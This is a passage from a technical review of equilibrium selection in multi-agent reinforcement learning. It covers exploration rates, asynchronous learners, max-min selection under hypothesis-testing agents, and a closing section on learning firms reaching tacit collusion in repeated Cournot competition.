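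Gradual updates are also common in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks replace tables of estimates. To keep training stable, algorithms such as Soft Actor-Critic keep a second copy of a network that slowly follows the first and supplies the learning targets. Martucci and colleagues suggest that a setting chosen for stability may also influence which equilibrium agents reach. They did not test this with neural networks, and their method gradually changes the estimates an agent acts on, not its learning targets.

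### Agents with different clocks

In both batch methods, all agents revise their strategies at the same time. This keeps each agent's environment fixed within a batch, but independent agents may have no way to agree on when to revise. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) lets each agent choose the lengths of its own batches. An agent's partner may then change strategy in the middle of a batch, so the agent's data for that batch come from play against two different strategies.

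Their solution is to keep the learning rate constant. The synchronised methods lower it as data accumulate, so the estimate becomes a simple average of all the rewards in the batch. Suppose an agent has tried an action 1,000 times when its partner changes strategy. After 50 more tries, the old rewards still make up 95 percent of a simple average. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, they make up only about half a percent of the estimate.

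Inertia also helps agents learn accurate values here. Agents often keep their strategies even when they could improve, so there are sometimes long periods in which nobody changes. Yongacoglu and colleagues proved that, with suitable settings, their agents are at an equilibrium with high probability in weakly acyclic games. The agents must explore at a small constant rate, and the longest batch can be at most a fixed multiple of the shortest.

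This guarantee also does not determine which equilibrium they reach, but different clocks can affect that. Suppose agent 1 in Battle of the Sexes prefers a1, agent 2 prefers a2, and each agent's inertia is 1/2. If they revise at the same times, they reach each agent's preferred equilibrium in half of all runs. If agent 2's batches are half as long as agent 1's, agent 2 has the first chance to give in and twice as many chances overall. Assuming that both learn accurate values, the pair ends at a1 in three quarters of runs. The agent that revises less often has the advantage, much like the agent that stopped exploring first in the previous section.

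### Ten actions

Games with more than two actions per agent can't be described simply as two equilibria with a border between them. Leonardos and Piliouras simulated two games with ten actions per agent, using the smooth equations and one-cycle schedules. They ran each game from 100 starting points, one near each combination of actions.

The first was a pure coordination game, in which agents receive a reward only if they choose the same action. The reward depended on the action, and the highest was 10. With strong exploration, the agents reached the best outcome from every starting point. With weaker exploration, they ended with a mean reward of 8.559.

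Strong exploration helps in this game because the action with the best equilibrium also earns the most against a random partner. When the partner picks each of the ten actions equally often, every action earns a tenth of its matching reward on average. In Stag Hunt, hare earns more than stag against a random partner, so strong exploration steers agents away from the better equilibrium.

In the second game, each combination of actions had a random value between 0 and 10, and the best combination again gave 10. When both agents explored strongly, every run ended at the best combination. When agent 2 explored less, every run ended at 9.561, so agents that had started close to the best combination did worse by exploring than they would have by staying where they were.

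Leonardos and Piliouras's table of values for this game helps explain why its outcome is less predictable. The best combination is for both agents to play their tenth action. If we treat the values as agent 2's rewards, its tenth action earns an average of 5.5 against a random partner, while its ninth earns 6.2. Heavy exploration by agent 1 therefore draws agent 2 away from the best combination at first, and whether the pair reaches it depends on how both agents reduce their exploration.

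### Critical rates in large random games

In *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games*, Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues (2024) asked how much exploration is needed to leave only one resting point in games with many players and actions. They drew payoffs from a normal distribution and varied the correlation ρ between players' payoffs. At ρ = 1 all players receive the same payoff, and at ρ = 0 their payoffs are unrelated.

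They used methods from the physics of disordered materials to study the limit of infinitely many actions. When the number of players p is also large, their results point to a simple formula for the critical exploration rate:

critical rate = (1 + ρ) × √(e(p − 1))

where e is about 2.718. For ten players the formula gives 4.9 if payoffs are unrelated and 9.9 if they are identical. These rates are relative to the typical differences between the average payoffs of actions when the other players choose at random. Such differences shrink as the number of actions grows, so the temperature in ordinary payoff units shrinks too. The critical rate with identical payoffs is also about twice the rate for a zero-sum game with many players, because agents with shared interests reinforce each other's choices.

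Chan and colleagues checked the theory in games with two players and 50 actions, three players and 12 actions, and five players and four actions. For each setting, they generated 40 games and started each from 100 random points. The simulations broadly matched the predicted boundary, though the predicted critical rate was too high, especially when payoffs were nearly unrelated. The exploration rate stayed constant in every run, and the agents followed the smooth equations.

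In the same model, some actions almost disappear from play as the number of actions grows. The theory predicts that this happens to between 0.01 and 1 percent of actions just above the critical rate, and the share can be much larger at lower rates. The smooth equations keep the values of these actions up to date, but ordinary Q-learners would hardly ever try them, so the delays that Goll and colleagues found with two actions could be a bigger problem with many.

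Chan and colleagues suggest the critical rate as a reasonable exploration rate, because it is the lowest rate at which agents cannot get stuck in a bad equilibrium because of where they start. They add that other rates may be better, depending on the goal. In Stag Hunt, the only resting point left when exploration is above the critical rate is on the hare side, so having a single resting point is not always desirable.

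### Setting exploration rates in a network

In most large systems, an agent interacts with only a few others. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, studied agents that each play a two-player game with every neighbour in a network and add up the payoffs. They proved that smooth Q-learning has a single resting point, and always reaches it, if each agent's temperature exceeds

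(number of neighbours) × (largest change in payoff that one neighbour can cause)

In Stag Hunt, a partner's switch changes an agent's payoff by at most 3, the amount a stag hunter loses when its partner switches to hare. Two agents therefore have a single resting point if both temperatures are above 3. This limit is much higher than necessary when the temperatures are equal, since anything above 0.363 is then enough. An agent's choices don't change if we subtract the same amount from both of its payoffs against a given action of its partner, and doing so can lower the limit from 3 to 1.25.

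The condition has the advantage of depending on how many neighbours each agent has, not on the total number of agents. If agents play Stag Hunt around a ring, each has two neighbours, so a temperature above 6 is enough for a ring of any size. If 100 agents all play each other, each has 99 neighbours and the threshold is 297.

High temperatures make play nearly random, so Hussain and colleagues also propose a rule for lowering them. It uses the most that any agent could gain by switching to its best reply. At a resting point, this gain is

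T × [ln(probability of the agent's most frequent action) + entropy of its strategy]

For two agents in Stag Hunt at T = 1, it is 0.22. The rule starts with temperatures that guarantee a single resting point and holds them until the agents reach it. It then lowers the temperature of whichever agent has the most to gain, and repeats this until learning no longer settles. The agents keep their strategies from the last resting point they reached. Someone must see every agent's strategy, so the agents cannot apply the rule independently.

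The rule brings agents close to a Nash equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. In Stag Hunt it leads to hare, as does any slow decline from high temperatures. In Battle of the Sexes it also determines which agent gets its preferred equilibrium. The guarantee requires temperatures above 1.5 for agent 1 and above 2 for agent 2. At those temperatures, agent 1 could gain about 0.05 by switching to its best reply, and agent 2 about 0.20. The rule therefore lowers agent 2's temperature first. Agent 2's temperature falls below 1.23 while agent 1 is still exploring heavily, and the pair ends at a2, the equilibrium that agent 2 prefers.

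## Exploration that depends on payoffs, 2025 to 2026

In most of the models so far, an agent's exploration rate stays constant or follows a schedule, regardless of how well the agent is doing. If agents explore less when they are doing well, as Bergin and Lipman suggested, pairs leave bad equilibria sooner than good ones. In Stag Hunt, this can move a pair from hare to stag, which no exploration schedule can do for plain Q-learners without lucky rewards.

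### Content and discontent agents

Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, gave each agent a mood that depends only on its own payoffs. A content agent repeats its usual action and occasionally experiments, keeping a new action only if it pays more. It becomes discontent if its payoff drops for two rounds in a row and it has not experimented. A discontent agent picks actions at random until it settles on one, which is more likely when its current payoff is high.

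In one of their examples, both agents get 50 at the payoff-dominant equilibrium and 40 at the risk-dominant one. Breaking up either equilibrium takes two experiments, but discontent agents are more likely to settle at the better one. To settle, both must accept their current payoffs, which happens with probability ε^0.10 at the better equilibrium and ε^0.12 at the other, where ε is the experimentation rate. As ε goes to zero, the pair spends nearly all its time at the better equilibrium. But at ε = 0.01, a discontent pair is only about 10 percent more likely to accept the better payoffs than the worse ones.

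Both agents have to accept, so their acceptance probabilities multiply and the exponents add. The rule therefore selects the pure equilibrium with the largest sum of payoffs. It requires that each agent can always change the other's payoff by changing its own action. This is true of both payoff tables in this report, but not of a Stag Hunt where hare gives the same payoff whatever the partner does.

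Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, used simpler moods. Their rule selects the outcome with the largest sum of payoffs, even when that outcome is not an equilibrium. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, it selects mutual cooperation, although either agent would gain by defecting alone. They had in mind engineering problems such as wind farms, where the sum of payoffs is the total power and it does not matter if a single turbine could produce more at the others' expense.

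### Testing beliefs about a partner

Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, combined payoff-dependent exploration with an idea that Dean Foster and Peyton Young had published in 2003, that agents could learn by testing their beliefs about each other statistically. Time is divided into long epochs, and in each epoch an agent does the following:

1. It holds a belief about how often its partner plays each action, chosen from a finite grid such as 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent.
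2. It plays a smooth best reply to that belief throughout the epoch. This is the Boltzmann rule applied to the payoffs it expects, at a low fixed temperature.
3. At the end of the epoch, it tests its belief with some fixed probability, by comparing the belief with how often the partner actually played each action. If they differ by more than a set tolerance plus an allowance for chance, it draws a new belief at random.
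4. If the belief passes, the agent usually keeps it, but it still draws a new one with probability ξ^f(U).

In the last step, U is the payoff the agent expects under its belief, ξ is a number between 0 and 1, and f is an increasing function with positive values. Yang and Wu call f(U) the transformed utility. The simplest choice is f(U) = U. With this choice and ξ = 0.01, an agent that expects a payoff of 1 explores after one in 100 passed tests, and an agent that expects a payoff of 3 explores after one in a million.

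Suppose two agents in Stag Hunt both expect their partner to hunt hare, and both are right. Their beliefs pass every test. Eventually agent 1 explores and happens to draw the belief that its partner nearly always hunts stag, so it hunts stag for a whole epoch. Agent 1's new belief is wrong because agent 2 is still hunting hare, and agent 2's old belief is wrong because agent 1 no longer is. Each belief fails its next test, and the agents keep drawing new ones until both have beliefs that match what the other does. They may end up back at hare, or they may both expect stag and be right.

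A single exploration by one agent is therefore enough to end any equilibrium, and the pair can move from there to any other. How hard an equilibrium is to leave depends only on how soon one of the agents explores, unlike in the models of the 1990s, where the switching thresholds played a part. When ξ is small, the first to explore is almost always the agent with the lowest transformed payoff.

### The least satisfied agent decides

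Yang and Wu proved that as ξ goes to zero, which makes both exploration and testing errors vanish, the only approximate Nash equilibria that remain stochastically stable are those with the highest minimum transformed payoff. If all agents use the same f, the rule selects the equilibrium where the worst-off agent's payoff is highest, which is known as max-min selection.

The next table applies the rule to the two games with f(U) = U and ξ = 0.01.

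| Equilibrium | Lower of the two payoffs | How often that agent explores |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, stag | 3 | 1 passed test in 1,000,000 |
| Stag Hunt, mixed | 1.8 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Stag Hunt, hare | 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Battle of the Sexes, a1 | 1 (agent 2) | 1 in 100 |
| Battle of the Sexes, a2 | 1 (agent 1) | 1 in 100 |
| Battle of the Sexes, mixed | 0.6 (agent 1) | 1 in 16 |

In Stag Hunt, the rule selects stag, although hare is risk-dominant. It would select stag for any increasing functions, even if the two agents had different ones, because each agent is more satisfied at stag than at hare. The mixed equilibrium is also harder to leave than hare.

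In Battle of the Sexes, a1 and a2 tie because the worse-off agent gets 1 at either equilibrium, and the other agent's higher payoff makes no difference. The agents spend most of their time at a1 and a2, and the split between them depends on details such as how often each agent tests its belief.

The earlier rules add the agents' payoffs because both agents must accept an outcome. Here, a single agent can end an outcome, so the lowest payoff matters instead, and the results can differ. The third game in the next table is the one with larger stakes for agent 1 from the 2017 paper by Yang, Piliouras and Basanta. It pays 10 and 2 at a1 and 5 and 4 at a2.

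| Game | Largest sum among pure equilibria | Largest sum among all outcomes | Highest minimum among equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | stag | stag | stag |
| Battle of the Sexes | a2 | a2 | tie |
| Larger stakes for agent 1 | a1 | a1 | a2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | mutual defection | mutual cooperation | mutual defection |

All these rules depend on how one agent's payoffs compare with another's, but the equilibria do not. Pradelski and Young note that multiplying an agent's payoffs or adding a constant to them changes how their rule behaves. In Battle of the Sexes, adding 0.1 to all of agent 1's payoffs would break the tie under max-min selection, because agent 1 would then get 1.1 at a2, giving a2 the higher minimum. The same change would not affect the final choice probabilities of Boltzmann Q-learners.

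### Why a restless agent can win

The agents can also break the tie by using different functions. Suppose agent 1 keeps f(U) = U and agent 2 uses f(U) = U − 0.1, so agent 2 explores more than agent 1 would at the same payoff. The transformed payoffs are 1.5 and 0.9 at a1, where the minimum is 0.9, and 1 and 1.9 at a2, where the minimum is 1. The rule now selects a2, which agent 2 prefers. Yang and Wu give an almost identical example. If agent 1 also subtracts 0.1, the tie returns.

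They also prove that if one agent's transformed payoff is always the lowest, the rule selects the equilibrium that agent likes best, so an agent can gain from being harder to satisfy.

With exploration schedules, the agent that kept exploring longest tended to concede in Battle of the Sexes. A schedule makes an agent explore just as much at its favourite equilibrium as at the other one. Under Yang and Wu's rule, by contrast, agent 2 often breaks up a1 but leaves a2 alone, because it gets a payoff of 2 there. If agent 2 instead explored at a high rate regardless of its payoff, it would end both equilibria equally often and gain nothing.

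The form of exploration also affects which equilibrium the agents reach. Under a schedule, agent 1 explores at a1 by playing a2 at scattered times, which can only push agent 2 towards a2. An agent that draws a new belief may instead change its play for a whole epoch. Its partner then discards its own belief, and both start again and can reach either equilibrium. The new beliefs are drawn at random, whereas the experiments of Naidu and colleagues are intentional, so what the agent wants affects only when it explores.

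Larger stakes also have the opposite effect under max-min selection. If we multiply agent 1's payoffs in Battle of the Sexes by 4, slow cooling at equal temperatures leads to a1, but max-min selection with f(U) = U leads to a2. Agent 1 now gets at least 4 at either pure equilibrium, so agent 2 is less satisfied at both, and the pair stays longest where agent 2 gets 2.

### What the result depends on

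The belief tests are needed because an agent's exploration depends on the payoff it expects, which may differ from the payoff it gets. In Battle of the Sexes, agent 1 could believe that agent 2 will play a1, while agent 2 believes that agent 1 will play a2. They would expect payoffs of 1.5 and 2 but get nothing. Without the tests, this would be the most stable outcome, because the lower of the two expected payoffs would be 1.5 instead of 1.

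The tests need informative observations. In the 2025 version, agents see each other's actions. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) extended the result to noisy signals, provided that, for at least some action of the agent's own, different behaviour by the partner leads to different signals. An agent's own payoff can serve as the signal, and in both of our tables it is enough, because it reveals what the partner did whichever action the agent plays. But the agent has to know its payoff table to interpret the signal and calculate its best reply, so these agents are not independent learners.

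The guarantee also requires a great deal of time. For Stag Hunt equilibria accurate to within 0.1, Yang and Wu's sufficient conditions require a grid of more than 12 million steps. With ξ = 0.01, each epoch must then last nearly 9 quadrillion rounds, because the tests have to distinguish neighbouring beliefs.

A much cruder version also works in this game, with agents choosing among only 11 beliefs, from 0 to 100 percent, a temperature of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.05. Stag and hare are then the only outcomes where both agents' beliefs pass the test, and epochs of about 35,000 rounds make the tests reliable enough for the proof. If each agent tests after half of its epochs, a pair at hare waits an average of about 35 million rounds before either agent explores, compared with about 35 billion for a pair at stag. Moving from hare to stag may take several explorations. The process strongly favors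 stag in the long run, but a training run of a million rounds is too short for this to matter.

In Battle of the Sexes, a small difference between the agents takes even longer to matter. When agent 2 subtracts 0.1 and ξ is 0.01, at least one agent explores only about 1.7 times as often at a1 as at a2. A ratio of 10 would require ξ to be as low as one in 10 billion, and agent 2 would then explore at a1 after only one in a billion passed tests. Subtracting 0.5 instead raises the ratio to about 9 at ξ = 0.01.

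### Memory, taking turns and collusion

Wang and Wu also extended the rule to games where agents care about future payoffs and can react to recent rounds. An agent's belief then covers what its partner will do after each possible history, and its exploration depends on the discounted sum of its payoffs. The selection result is the same, with this sum in place of the single-round payoff.

They proved that, with the other settings fixed, a longer memory never lowers the minimum that the rule selects. This is because agents with a longer memory can ignore the oldest round, so every equilibrium that uses a short memory is still available to them, and the longer memory may add better ones.

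In Battle of the Sexes, memory can raise the payoff of the less satisfied agent, who gets 1 without it. Agents that remember one round can alternate between a1 and a2, and neither gains by breaking the pattern. If they are patient, this is worth about 1.25 per round to agent 1 and 1.5 to agent 2. Agents that remember two rounds can play a1 twice for every time they play a2, which gives each an average of 4/3. Max-min selection therefore favours taking turns over staying at either equilibrium. Verbeeck and colleagues had to build turn-taking into their method, whereas here agents could arrive at it by drawing and testing beliefs.

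The same preference for mutually good outcomes can harm people outside the game. Wang and Wu applied the rule to repeated Cournot competition, a model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Firms would all earn more if they all produced less, but in a single round each gains by producing more than its share.

For example, suppose two firms with no costs each choose a whole number of units to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If each produced only 3 units, the price would be 6 and each would earn 18, for the highest possible joint profit of 36. If one firm then cheated by producing 4, it would earn 20 in that round.

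Memory lets the firms punish cheating. They can each produce 3 normally and 4 if either has deviated in the last two rounds. A firm that cheats earns 2 more in that round and 2 less in each of the next two. If the firms observe output accurately, this plan is an equilibrium whenever the discount factor exceeds about 0.62.

Producing 4 in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the existence of a collusive equilibrium does not show that firms will reach it. But the rule selects the equilibrium with the highest minimum payoff, so the selected outcome must be about as good for the worse-off firm as the plan with punishments. Wang and Wu proved that under suitable conditions, every stochastically stable outcome gives the lowest-earning firm more than the lowest profit in the competitive equilibrium, and they describe collusion in this case as inevitable. When all firms have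 the same costs and equal outputs maximise joint profit, profits can come arbitrarily close to those of a monopoly. The firms make no agreement, and none of them tries to maximise joint profit.

When firms are unequal, the guarantee covers only the lowest profit, so a firm that would do very well under competition might earn less at the selected outcome than it would under competition.

The conditions are demanding. Firms must have a long enough memory, care enough about the future and see each other's outputs with little noise. They must all use the same function f, and someone must choose suitable settings for the temperature, tolerance and belief grid. As usual, exploration must also be extremely rare. Wang and Wu add that firms need to know the payoffs and coordinate their epochs. Firms must also restart the game many times within an epoch, because the histories at the start of a game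 occur only once per run.

Earlier simulations found that ordinary Q-learners can sustain collusion too, but this theorem does not cover them. The theorem's method also becomes unwieldy as memory grows. If each firm in the example can produce 0 to 6 units and observes outputs without noise, it needs a belief about its rival for each of 2,451 histories when it remembers two rounds, and for more than 120,000 when it remembers three.
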